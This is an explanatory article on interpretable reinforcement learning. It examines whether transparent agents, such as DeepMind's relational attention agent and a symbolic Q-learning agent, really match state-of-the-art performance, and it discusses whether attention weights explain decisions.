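# Transparent reinforcement learning agents built for a single task, and whether they match the state of the art

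## Transparent agents and the claim that they match the best

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to train agents for board games, video games, robot arms and traffic lights. Most of the well-known successes come from deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. Such a network can contain millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the agent chose one action over another. This makes the agent hard to debug, and it is a more serious problem in medicine or driving, where people want to inspect a controller before they let it act.

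Some researchers therefore build agents whose own structure a person can understand. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) say in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most such agents handle only one task but usually do as well as the best on it. Many in the field assume instead that transparency lowers performance. Whether the paper's claim is true depends a good deal on what "transparent" and "the best" mean.

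### How an agent learns

In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts in the lower left square. A charger is in the upper right square and a hole is in the lower right one. Reaching the charger earns 10 points, falling into the hole loses 10, and either event ends the episode. Every other move earns nothing, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was.

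The state is the square the robot occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines it by its states, its actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action. In harder problems the agent observes only part of the state, as a player does when fog covers part of a map.

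The agent tries to maximise its total future reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, γ. If γ = 0.9, each move of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The robot needs three moves to reach the charger from the lower left square, so the 10 points are delayed by two moves and are worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 at the start.

A Q-value attaches a number of this kind to every pair of state and action. It is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and follows its policy afterwards. For the best policy on this floor, the Q-values (rounded to one decimal) are:

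| Square | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Upper middle | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Lower left | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Lower middle | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | −10 |

To act well, the robot only has to find the row for its square and take the action with the largest number. At the start, though, it has none of these numbers. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, can begin with a table of zeros and corrects one entry after every move:

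Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the square the robot just left, a is the move it made, r is the reward, and s′ is the square where it landed. max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the row for the new square. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward the new estimate.

Suppose α = 0.5 and the robot moves right by chance from the upper middle square into the charger. This ends the episode, so no further reward can follow, and the entry for "right" in that square's row rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the next episode, the robot moves up from the lower middle square to the upper middle one. The move earns nothing, but the upper middle square's row now contains a 5, so the entry for "up" in the lower middle square's row rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over many episodes, the value spreads backward from the charger, one square at a time. The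 robot must also keep trying moves that look bad, usually by picking a random action with some small probability and the best-looking one otherwise. If it keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, the table converges on the values of the best policy.

Sixteen numbers are easy to store and read, but a table for camera images would need far more. d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, point out that a black-and-white image of n by m pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power n × m possible states. For a ten-by-ten image, that number has 241 digits. No table can hold a row for each state, and no agent would see the same image often enough to fill one in.

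So a neural network replaces the table. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes pixels as input and outputs one Q-value per action. In other designs, the network outputs the policy directly, often with an estimate of how good the current state is. The update rule keeps its logic, but it now adjusts weights that all states share, so a correction after one image also changes the values for thousands of similar images. This lets the agent handle images it has not seen before, but it also means that the guarantee for the table no longer holds and that there is no row for a person to look up.

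### Transparent by design, or explained afterwards

Researchers can respond to an unreadable network with a post hoc explanation, which analyses the agent after training without changing it, or they can build a transparent agent instead. One post hoc method that Heuillet and colleagues describe blurs a small patch of an Atari game's screen, measures how much the agent's policy changes, and repeats this across the screen to map the areas that matter. A transparent agent needs no such tool, because people are supposed to understand its structure directly.

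The main argument for transparency is that a person can read the agent's actual decision rule instead of relying on a post hoc explanation. Glanois and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such an explanation can look sensible and still misrepresent how the network works.

Distillation trains a simple policy, such as a small decision tree, to imitate a trained network. The result can be either a transparent agent or a post hoc explanation, and Glanois and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the tree or the network chooses the actions. A tree that replaces the network is a transparent agent, judged by how well it performs. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree is a post hoc explanation, judged by how faithfully it copies the network. Such a tree has no performance score of its own to compare, because it never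 acts.

Transparency also comes in degrees. The robot on its six squares can show how far apart they are.

A readable policy is the most demanding version of transparency. The robot's policy fits in one sentence: "If the square to the right is the hole, go up; otherwise, go right." Anyone can check that this leads to the charger from all four squares. Real examples are written as if-then rules, decision trees, equations or short programs. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable substitute to an opaque policy, though some of the 54 had aims other than explanation.

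A readable value function lets a person see what the agent predicts for each action, even if a neural network computes the numbers. Suppose the robot keeps separate Q-values for "charger" and "hole". In the lower middle square, "right" scores 0 for the charger and −10 for the hole, while "up" scores 9 for the charger and 0 for the hole. A person can see that the robot goes up to reach the charger and avoid the hole, but may not be able to see how the network computed the 9.

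When an agent's inputs are readable, a person can see which facts were available to it, but not necessarily how it uses them to choose an action. For example, the agent might receive "charger: one up, one right; hole: one right" instead of an image, and an opaque network could still turn those facts into an action.

The weakest version of a transparent agent is a network with one component that people can inspect. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent, built at the AI laboratory DeepMind, that computes how much weight each part of an image should give every other part. People can plot these attention weights. For the robot, the plot might show a strong link between its own square and the hole. This is a useful hint about what influenced the decision, but the network has further layers between the weights and the action, and the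 plot doesn't show what they do.

Glanois and colleagues use two stricter terms. A model is simulatable if a person could carry out its computation by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Simulatability depends on size, so a network with a handful of units may qualify while a huge decision tree does not. They rate decision-tree policies as simulatable, logic rules as decomposable, and the DeepMind agent's interpretability as "Weak". They also observe that most work on directly learning a fully interpretable policy deals only with small toy problems. A general claim about "transparent agents" can therefore mix very readable agents on easy tasks with barely readable ones on hard tasks.

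Surveys disagree on which designs count as transparent. Heuillet and colleagues treat splitting rewards into named parts as a transparent method, because the agent learns the parts together with its policy. Glanois and colleagues list the same work among methods for explaining an agent.

### What the 2020 survey claims

Heuillet and colleagues posted their survey in August 2020, and the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* published it in 2021. They note that the standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not transparent by nature, and that most researchers who want transparency have built an algorithm for one specific task. They claim that "most of the time", and in contrast to standard machine learning models, transparent agents "can achieve state of the art performance in these specific tasks". The contrast is probably that a linear regression or a small decision tree is usually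 less accurate than a neural network, whereas a transparent agent usually performs as well as an opaque one on the task it was built for.

The survey cites three works in support:

- *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the DeepMind paper with the attention weights. Its authors tested the agent on a puzzle of keys and locked boxes and on small scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II.
- *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, by the group at City, University of London. Their agent learns from object types and positions in a grid game where it must collect some objects and avoid others.
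- *Shapley Q-value*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Zhang, Kim and Gu on teams of agents that earn a single shared reward. Their method divides the reward according to each agent's contribution, with a formula from game theory.

The three cited papers can show that transparent agents "can achieve" such performance, but not that they do so "most of the time". The survey's diagram lists fourteen works under transparent algorithms, at least one of which is a software toolbox rather than an agent, and the survey's sentence cites no score for any work beyond those three.

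The survey does offer a reason why transparency might not reduce performance. Many of these methods build knowledge of the task into the agent, for instance by sorting rewards into types, and Heuillet and colleagues say that this generally improves performance as well. That is plausible, but it also suggests another explanation for any good result, namely that the hand-supplied knowledge produced it and an opaque agent with the same knowledge would have done equally well.

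Other researchers assume the opposite. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the same month, treat a trade-off between performance and transparency as a basic trait of AI models. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, write that people in mission-critical settings often deploy a simpler, more readable algorithm and accept worse performance. *BASIL* (2025), which presents a method for evolving policies made of readable rules, also describes the trade-off as a long-standing obstacle. None of these remarks is a measurement, and both 2025 papers introduce methods meant to ease the problem they describe. Glanois and colleagues find the common opinion hard to challenge given deep learning's record, but they also mention work in which simple linear policies performed well compared with more advanced deep agents. Settling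 the question therefore requires looking at individual agents.

### What to ask of each agent

State of the art here means the best score anyone had reported on the same task, under the same test conditions, by a stated date. The answers to six questions show whether a transparent agent reached that score and whether its transparency affected the result.

Zambaldi and colleagues invented Box-World, a puzzle of keys and boxes, for the same paper that introduced their agent. A new task has no earlier results to match, so a win there means only that the agent beat the other agents its designers chose to run. The StarCraft II scenarios are better evidence in this respect, because other teams had already published scores on them.

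A comparison with the state of the art should account for the task knowledge that designers supplied by hand, such as object types, rules and reward categories. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues gave their agent the type and position of every object and left out image recognition. This was reasonable, since they wanted to study learning and decision-making separately. But an agent that starts from a list of objects has an easier problem than one that starts from pixels, so a comparison between the two partly measures the advantage of being given the list.

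A claim that an agent matches the best depends on the strength of the baselines, the agents it is compared against. Matching a published record from a well-funded team is a hard test, but matching a rival that the researchers rebuilt themselves may be an easy one, especially if they simplified it. The group at City, University of London openly reported that it had rebuilt and simplified an earlier symbolic agent for its comparison.

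The cleanest way to test whether the transparent part of a new agent caused its gain is to train a control agent, a version with that part removed or replaced. Zambaldi and colleagues, for example, replaced their attention blocks with ordinary image-processing layers and trained the result in the same way. If the control agent scores about as well as the full one, something else produced the record, such as a larger network or better training. The record may still be genuine, but it then provides little evidence about transparency.

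The three works that the survey cites date from 2018 and 2019. An agent that matched the best of its year can fall far behind as opaque agents improve, so the claim that transparent agents match the state of the art today also needs a comparison with later scores.

In the survey's summary table, Heuillet and colleagues list experts as the only audience for all three works they cite. Papers on explainable reinforcement learning rarely include tests with readers. Of the 238 that Saulières examined, 55 included a user study and 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. Roughly three in four therefore had no user study to show whether anyone besides the agent's builders could understand it.

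## A relational attention agent in Box-World and StarCraft II

Among the works cited in the 2020 survey, the DeepMind agent has the best claim to the state of the art because of its StarCraft II scores. Its designers also gave it very little task knowledge, providing neither a list of objects nor rules. Its transparency is harder to judge.

### The puzzle and the network

In Box-World, the agent moves one pixel at a time around a 12-by-12-pixel room. A coloured pixel on its own is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. Two coloured pixels side by side are a box. The right pixel is the lock, which opens only with a key of the same colour, and the left pixel is the content, usually another key. One box contains a white gem.

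The agent earns 10 points for collecting the gem and 1 for each box it opens on the way. But every key works only once, and if the agent opens a box that leads to a dead end, it loses a point and the level ends. If a blue key fits two blue locks, the agent has to work out which one leads to the gem before it uses the key.

The agent first passes the image through two convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels. This produces a grid with 24 numbers in every cell. The agent then adds each cell's x and y coordinates, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Zambaldi and colleagues call each cell an entity, although most cells contain empty floor and nothing at this stage separates objects from background.

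Next comes self-attention, a calculation that passes information between all pairs of cells, however far apart they are. From each cell, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value vectors. The query and key vectors determine how strongly two cells are linked, and the value vector contains the information that passes along the link. (Key vectors have nothing to do with the keys in the game.) The whole calculation fits in one line:

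A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the query, key and value vectors of all cells, one row per cell, and d is the length of a key vector. The softmax produces the attention weights, also one row per cell.

Suppose a room contains only a blue key, a blue lock and a red lock, and d = 4. The blue key's query vector is (2, 0, 1, 1). The network multiplies it, number by number, with each object's key vector and adds up the products. (The numbers here are invented, and the real agent also rescales each vector first.)

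| Object | Key vector | Product with the query | Divided by √4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue lock | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Red lock | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The blue key itself | (0, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Softmax turns the scores 3, 1 and 0 into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 23.8.

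The network then uses these weights to mix the value vectors. Suppose the first two numbers of each value vector give an object's position relative to the blue key. The blue lock is 5 squares to the right and 2 up, and the red lock is 1 to the right and 8 up. The mixture is about (4.3, 2.6), so the blue key's cell now holds a rough direction to the lock it opens. In a trained network, nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, and they may have no simple meaning.

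The Box-World agent runs two to four of these calculations side by side, each with its own vectors. It joins their results, passes them through a small network and adds the output to the original cells. These steps make up one attention block. A second block can build on the first block's output. If the blue key's cell already contains information about the blue lock, the next block can link it to whatever the contents of the box behind that lock can open.

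After the last block, the agent keeps only the largest value of each feature across all cells, which reduces the grid to a list of numbers. Four more layers turn this list into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of how good the current state is. During training, 100 copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a single learner.

The agent contains no logical rules. The 2020 survey wrongly describes it as using inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples, and as expressing its policy in first-order logic. Zambaldi and colleagues borrowed an idea from older logic-based agents, that relations between objects help an agent to generalise, and built a network that learns such relations as weights. The agent in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive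 Logic Programming* (2020) does use inductive logic programming. In a block-stacking task, it learns up to six rules for a predicate move(X, Y), which determines what to place on what.

### Results in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the path to the gem had one to four boxes, with up to four branches leading to dead ends. An agent that moved at random solved 2.3% of the one-box levels and none of the four-box levels.

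The control agent had three to six blocks of convolutional layers instead of the attention blocks. Zambaldi and colleagues tested both agents, without further training, on longer paths and on key-lock combinations that had appeared in training only on dead-end branches.

| Levels solved | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of level as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
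| Path of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Path of 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New key-lock combinations | 97% | 13% |

The last row is a demanding test because using those combinations in training could only lose an agent points, so an agent that had memorised good and bad pairs would avoid them. The relational agent used them anyway when they led to the gem. One attention block was enough when the dead-end branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more than one.

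The control agent does worse because it is poorly suited to linking distant objects. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a standard convolutional layer moves information by only one square, so linking objects N squares apart takes N layers. A control agent with three blocks has six such layers, but the room is 12 squares wide, so its final layers have to link objects that are more than six squares apart. Nothing in the design of those final layers makes them treat a key and a lock the same way in different parts of the room. An attention block links any two squares in one step.

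So the comparison is good evidence that attention caused the agent's success in Box-World, though Zambaldi and colleagues designed the game to require this kind of linking.

Other researchers have since adopted the game, but they usually changed it. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) uses a variant on a 14 by 14 grid, and *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (2019) adds a version called bridge BoxWorld. *Relational-Grid-World* (2020) tests its agent on very short problems, the longest of which has two key-lock pairs and no dead ends. *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (2021) gives its agent a great deal of task knowledge by supplying ready-made steps of the form "get the key of colour k". *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) still uses the game.

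One reason for the simpler versions is the amount of training the full game requires. Jiang and colleagues report that the original agents needed between 200 million and 1.4 billion steps to learn it. They could run only 10 million, so they shrank the room to 10 by 10 and the path to two boxes, with a single dead end. Because the versions differ so much, their scores can't be used to tell whether anyone has beaten the original agent. That agent also solved over 98% of ordinary levels, which left little room for improvement on them.

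### Results in the StarCraft II mini-games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released seven mini-games for training agents, and the paper *StarCraft II* (2017) reported the first scores. Each mini-game isolates one skill. In Defeat Roaches, the agent controls nine marines against four stronger enemies, earning 10 points for each enemy destroyed and losing 1 for each marine killed. In Build Marines, it must gather minerals, build a supply depot and then build barracks before it can train marines.

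Zambaldi and colleagues compared their two agents with earlier agents, a tester at DeepMind, and a grandmaster (a player in the game's top league). All figures are mean scores.

| Mini-game | DeepMind tester | Grandmaster | Random policy | FullyConv LSTM | PBT-A3C | Control agent | Relational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 26 | 28 | 1 | 26 | – | 27 | 27 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 133 | 177 | 17 | 104 | 101 | 187 | 196 |
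| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 46 | 61 | 4 | 44 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Defeat Roaches | 41 | 215 | 1 | 98 | 132 | 295 | 303 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 729 | 727 | 23 | 96 | 125 | 602 | 736 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 6880 | 7566 | 12 | 3351 | 3345 | 5055 | 4906 |
| Build Marines | 138 | 133 | under 1 | 6 | 0 | 120 | 123 |

The relational agent beats two deep agents from 2017, PBT-A3C and the early baseline FullyConv LSTM, on every game for which they have a score. It also beats the grandmaster on four of the seven games.

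But the control agent, which has no attention blocks, also beats every earlier agent in the table on all seven games. It beats the relational agent on Collect Minerals And Gas, by 5055 to 4906, although the paper's text says that the relational agent did at least as well on every game.

Little of the record depends on attention, because the control agent achieved most of the improvement without it. On Build Marines, the best earlier score in the table was 6. The control agent raised it by 114 points and the relational agent by 117, so the control agent achieved 97% of the relational agent's gain. The figure is 95% on Defeat Roaches, 92% on Find And Defeat Zerglings and 90% on Collect Mineral Shards. The gap is large only on Defeat Zerglings And Banelings, where the control agent still achieved 78%.

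Zambaldi and colleagues attribute the improvement that both agents share to a better learning algorithm, more careful tuning, longer training, an improved architecture and a different way of selecting actions. They trained each agent for 10 billion steps, compared with 600 million for the 2017 baselines, and ran about 100 experiments per mini-game.

Some of the remaining differences may also be noise. Each mean comes from only 30 episodes, and scores in these games vary a lot. In the master's thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Micro Battles in StarCraft 2* (Leiden University, 2023), Prins measured a standard deviation of 23 points per episode on Defeat Roaches for a much weaker agent. If the scores of DeepMind's agents varied by the same amount, the difference between two 30-episode means would have a standard error of about 6 points, compared with the relational agent's lead of 8 points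 on that game. Stronger agents' scores probably vary more, since they survive for more rounds.

The evidence that the relational agent could generalise was also less clear in StarCraft II than in Box-World. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents to collect minerals with two marines, then tested them with five. The best relational agent did better than the control agents, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank with larger networks.

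The survey is therefore right that this agent reached the state of the art, and adding attention did not noticeably lower its scores. However, most of the improvement over earlier agents came from better training, and an ordinary opaque network trained the same way scored nearly as high.

### Later scores

Agents trained on less data have scored much lower. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided two of the mini-games into steps chosen by people, such as building a refinery before collecting gas. The resulting agent averaged 6.7 on Build Marines and 478.5 on Collect Minerals And Gas, against the relational agent's 123 and 4906. It was easier to understand in one respect, because each step had its own learning curve. When one training run failed, the curves showed that the agent had never properly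 learned to build barracks. But it had at most 10 million training samples, a thousandth of DeepMind's total, so we can't conclude that its readability caused the low scores.

Prins trained an agent called MicroStar on a single home computer and compared it with published results on the three mini-games that are purely about combat:

| Mini-game | MicroStar | Relational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 16 | 62 |
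| Defeat Roaches | 53 | 303 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 131 | 736 |

The relational agent still had the highest mean of any agent on all three in July 2023, five years after its release. Prins lists another agent with self-attention that scored 136 on Defeat Zerglings And Banelings, so attention alone doesn't produce a score like 736.

The record probably lasted partly because few teams had the resources to challenge it. Xu and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's experiments took 10,500 years of playing time for each mini-game. Prins estimates about 3,600 years for a single agent, and there were roughly 100 agents per game. The two estimates differ so much partly because DeepMind's description of the training time is ambiguous, as Prins notes.

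The leading teams had also moved on to the full game, which has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019. *SCC*, the paper that introduced the later agent StarCraft Commander, reports that it defeated grandmasters using about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. AlphaStar's network includes a transformer, a design built from self-attention, alongside a memory component. *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* (2021) describes their separate contributions as hard to judge. Self-attention is one part of AlphaStar's very large deep network and doesn't make the agent readable.

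### What the attention maps show

The argument that the relational agent is transparent depends on its attention maps. The paper's 2019 revision, *Deep reinforcement learning with relational inductive biases*, still lists interpretability among the design's benefits.

To make the maps, Zambaldi and colleagues drew arrows from each object on the path to the gem in a Box-World level, with darker arrows for larger weights. In one of the parallel attention calculations, most of each key's weight went to the locks it could open. In another, most of each key's weight went to the agent's position, which might help the agent navigate.

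A key and its lock have the same colour, so the network might only have been matching colours. Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, so that a key no longer resembled its lock. The network's attention still went from keys to the right locks, and from locks to the right keys. This is decent evidence that the network had learned which objects belong together.

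However, the maps don't show the hardest part of the decision, which is why the agent chooses one option over another. If a blue key fits two blue locks, one leading to the gem and the other to a dead end, the map highlights both. In the worked example, changing the red lock to blue would give each lock a weight of 0.49. The choice between them depends on later parts of the network.

The published attention maps also come from Box-World, but the agent set its records in StarCraft II, where it is harder to interpret. There, it shrinks its view of the game to an 8 by 8 grid and passes the grid through a memory layer before the attention blocks. Each cell combines a patch of the main screen with a patch of the small overview map, and the two patches usually show different places. An arrow between two cells would have no obvious meaning, unlike an arrow from a key to a lock in Box-World.

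### Whether attention weights explain decisions

Researchers who work on text have debated this question in more detail. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction.

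Jain and Wallace found neither consistently. Agreement between the weights and a standard measure of word importance was mostly below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on the word "waste", but they found a different set of weights, concentrated on words like "was", that produced practically the same prediction.

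The agreement was much better in simpler networks that process each word separately, probably because the other networks mix information between words before applying attention. In those networks, a weight on "waste" also applies to the words around it. The DeepMind agent has a similar problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the input to an attention layer isn't necessarily the input to the model. By the second attention block, the agent's representation of the cell where a key sits already contains information from all over the room.

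In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding about weak agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without training a network that would produce them. A network's learned weights could still be one valid explanation, even if others exist.

In one of their own tests, they forced a network to give every word the same weight. On a set of news articles, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that attention can't explain a prediction if the network doesn't need it. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there.

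Another test used the learned weights in a simpler network that couldn't see a word's context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights trained to be misleading. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words were important. On the anaemia task, though, the misleading weights worked just as well as the learned ones.

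According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that words with the highest attention weights generally influenced the output more than words with the lowest, but that a considerable number of words often had to be removed before the decision changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's check of whether a task needs attention has different results for the DeepMind agent's two tasks. In Box-World, performance dropped sharply without attention, so the attention maps pass this first check. In StarCraft II, the control agent did nearly as well on most games, so the maps might explain little about how the relational agent plays. The comparison isn't exact, because the control agent had other layers in place of attention. The relational agent may still rely on attention even if a different agent can do well without it.

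Other designs of reinforcement learning agents have been tested directly. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), the researchers took a trained Atari agent and deleted every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one. In four games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent played as well as before. This suggests that it got its information from the areas the attention map highlights. The test doesn't show how the agent used that information to choose a move.

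*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares the attention of agents and human experts, and finds that agents whose focus was more like the experts' tended to play better. Its maps measure how much each part of the image affects the output, rather than showing attention weights. Similarity to human attention doesn't prove that an agent decides for human reasons. The paper cites research that found maps of this kind better suited to exploration than to explanation.

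A direct test of the DeepMind agent's attention maps would be to cut the attention link between a key and its lock in a trained network and see whether the agent stops heading for that lock. Zambaldi and colleagues report no such experiment. Their best support for the maps is indirect. The agent solved 97% of levels with new key-lock combinations, as one would expect if it had learned a general relation like "this key opens this lock".

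## Symbolic Q-learning in a grid game of collecting objects

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues built an agent that the 2020 survey also cites as reaching the state of the art. The DeepMind agent started from pixels and used a deep network to make its decisions. This agent starts from a list of objects and keeps everything it learns in tables of Q-values, so a person can look up every number that goes into a decision. That makes it far more transparent, but the evidence for its performance is weaker because it comes from a very simple game.

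### The game

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a walled grid that contains plus signs and minus signs. When it steps on an object, the object disappears. The agent gains 1 point for a plus and loses 1 for a minus. The game ends when the agent has collected every plus or made 100 moves. In the fixed layout, the objects always form the same pattern, while in the random layout they start in new places each time.

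The game comes from *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016). The three researchers designed it at Imperial College London to test a prototype, and they drew the good objects as crosses and the bad ones as circles.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues compared agents mainly by the percentage of collected objects that were good. An agent that ignores the difference between good and bad objects scores about 50%, because there are equal numbers of each. But an agent that collects one good object and nothing else scores 100%, so they also reported total points.

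Ordinary Q-learning works poorly even in a game this small, because its table needs a row for each state. On a 10-by-10 board with 16 objects in fixed places, each object may still be there or not, which gives 65,536 combinations, and the agent can be on any of about 100 squares. The table would need roughly 6.5 million rows, and vastly more if the objects started in random places.

### One table for each pair of object types

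Garnelo and colleagues' method, deep symbolic reinforcement learning, first turns the image into a list of objects. A small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct 5,000 random images of the game, and the pixels that activate it most strongly mark where the objects are. Objects that produce similar activations get the same type. The researchers did not specify the types, but they chose by hand how similar two objects must be to share one.

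The agent then tracks each object from one frame to the next and records the relative positions of objects that are within a certain distance of each other.

Finally, it learns a separate Q-table for each pair of types. The table for the agent and a plus has rows for relations such as "the plus is two squares above", and every plus on the board shares this table. On a 10-by-10 board, there are only 361 possible relative positions, however many objects there are. To choose an action, the agent looks up the row for each nearby object, adds the Q-values and takes the action with the largest total:

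action = argmax over A of Σ Q(sₖ, A)

Here sₖ is the position of object k relative to the agent, and A is one of the four moves. If the agent moves up toward a plus, a person can find the Q-value that favoured this move and see which object it came from.

The 2016 symbolic agent scored about 70% on the fixed layout, while a DQN reached 100% by learning to walk down a diagonal that contained only good objects. On random layouts, the symbolic agent still scored about 70%, but the DQN stayed around 50%, no better than chance. The results were similar when Garnelo and colleagues trained both agents on the fixed layout and tested them on random ones.

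### Two changes to the method

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version of the 2016 agent and identified two problems with it. Their solution, symbolic reinforcement learning with common sense, changes one step in learning and one in choosing actions.

The learning problem is a simple case of credit assignment. Suppose the agent moves up onto a plus while a minus is two squares to its left. The rebuilt agent uses the point it earns to update the tables for both objects, so it also learns that moving up is good when a minus is two squares to the left. The new agent uses a nonzero reward to update only the entry for the object it touched, whose relative position is (0, 0). When the reward is zero, it updates the entries for all objects with the ordinary Q-learning rule, as the rebuilt agent does.

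The other change gives nearby objects more influence. The agent divides each Q-value by the square of the straight-line distance dₖ to the object before adding them up:

action = argmax over A of Σ Q(sₖ, A) / dₖ²

Suppose there is a plus directly above the agent and a minus three squares above it, with these invented Q-values for moving up:

| Object | Distance | Q(up) | Q(up) divided by squared distance |
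|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minus | 3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.8 |

The plain sum is 0, so moving up looks no better than moving across empty floor. The weighted sum is 0.8, and the agent takes the plus. (In a perfectly trained table, a minus three squares away would have a Q-value of 0, because the agent could still walk around it. The weighting therefore also limits the damage from bad entries.)

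Plain addition can fail even when every table is perfect. Suppose there are four pluses, one in each direction, each two squares from the agent, and γ = 0.9. All four moves have the same total, so the agent picks one at random, say up. The upper plus is now one square away. Moving up again would earn 1 point but leave the agent four squares from each of the other pluses, whose Q-values for that move are 0.66 each, for a total of 2.97. Moving back down has a Q-value of 0.81 for each of the four pluses, or 3.24 in total, so the agent returns to the middle, and the same thing happens again until the game ends. With the distance weighting, the totals are 1.34 for up and 1.22 for down, so the agent takes the plus.

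The cause is that each Q-value assumes the agent will head straight for one particular object from then on, but it can't head for all four at once. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that such a sum overestimates the value of actions when the parts disagree about what to do, and calls the resulting traps "attractors". In its simplest example, an agent can pursue either of two goals or stay where it is. If the goals are worth the same, the agent stays put forever whenever γ is above 0.5, and d'Avila Garcez and colleagues used 0.9.

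### Results

They ran each algorithm 10 times for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of collected objects that were good, with the figures for the 2016 agent and DQN taken from Garnelo and colleagues:

| Training and test | 2016 agent | DQN | 2018 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout for both | 70% | almost 100% | over 90% |
| Trained on fixed, tested on random | 70% | 50% | almost 100% |

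The second row shows zero-shot transfer, since the agents did no further learning on the random layouts. When d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained agents on random layouts from the start, the 2018 agent was again the only one in their own runs to learn an effective policy. In an easier test with a single plus on the board, both the 2018 agent and the rebuilt 2016 agent needed far fewer moves than ordinary Q-learning as the grid grew.

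They also tried each change to the method separately. Each improved performance, but the agent needed both to do very well on all the tasks. They give no scores for the agents with only one change.

The 2018 agent failed one transfer test. The researchers trained agents on a tiny board with one plus and one minus, then moved the objects. In one new arrangement, the 2018 agent and the rebuilt agent both avoided the minus and took the plus. In another, both took the minus first in every episode. Ordinary Q-learning moved at random there, and so did better.

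This failure occurred because the tables store a separate value for each action, so an agent can learn that moving right into a minus is bad without learning the same about moving up into one. During training, the agent had never moved up into a minus from directly below it, so the entry for that move had received no penalty and nothing stopped the agent from stepping on the minus on its way to the plus. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues attribute the problem to Q-learning itself, which learns about actions in particular states and can't learn simply that a square with a minus is bad.

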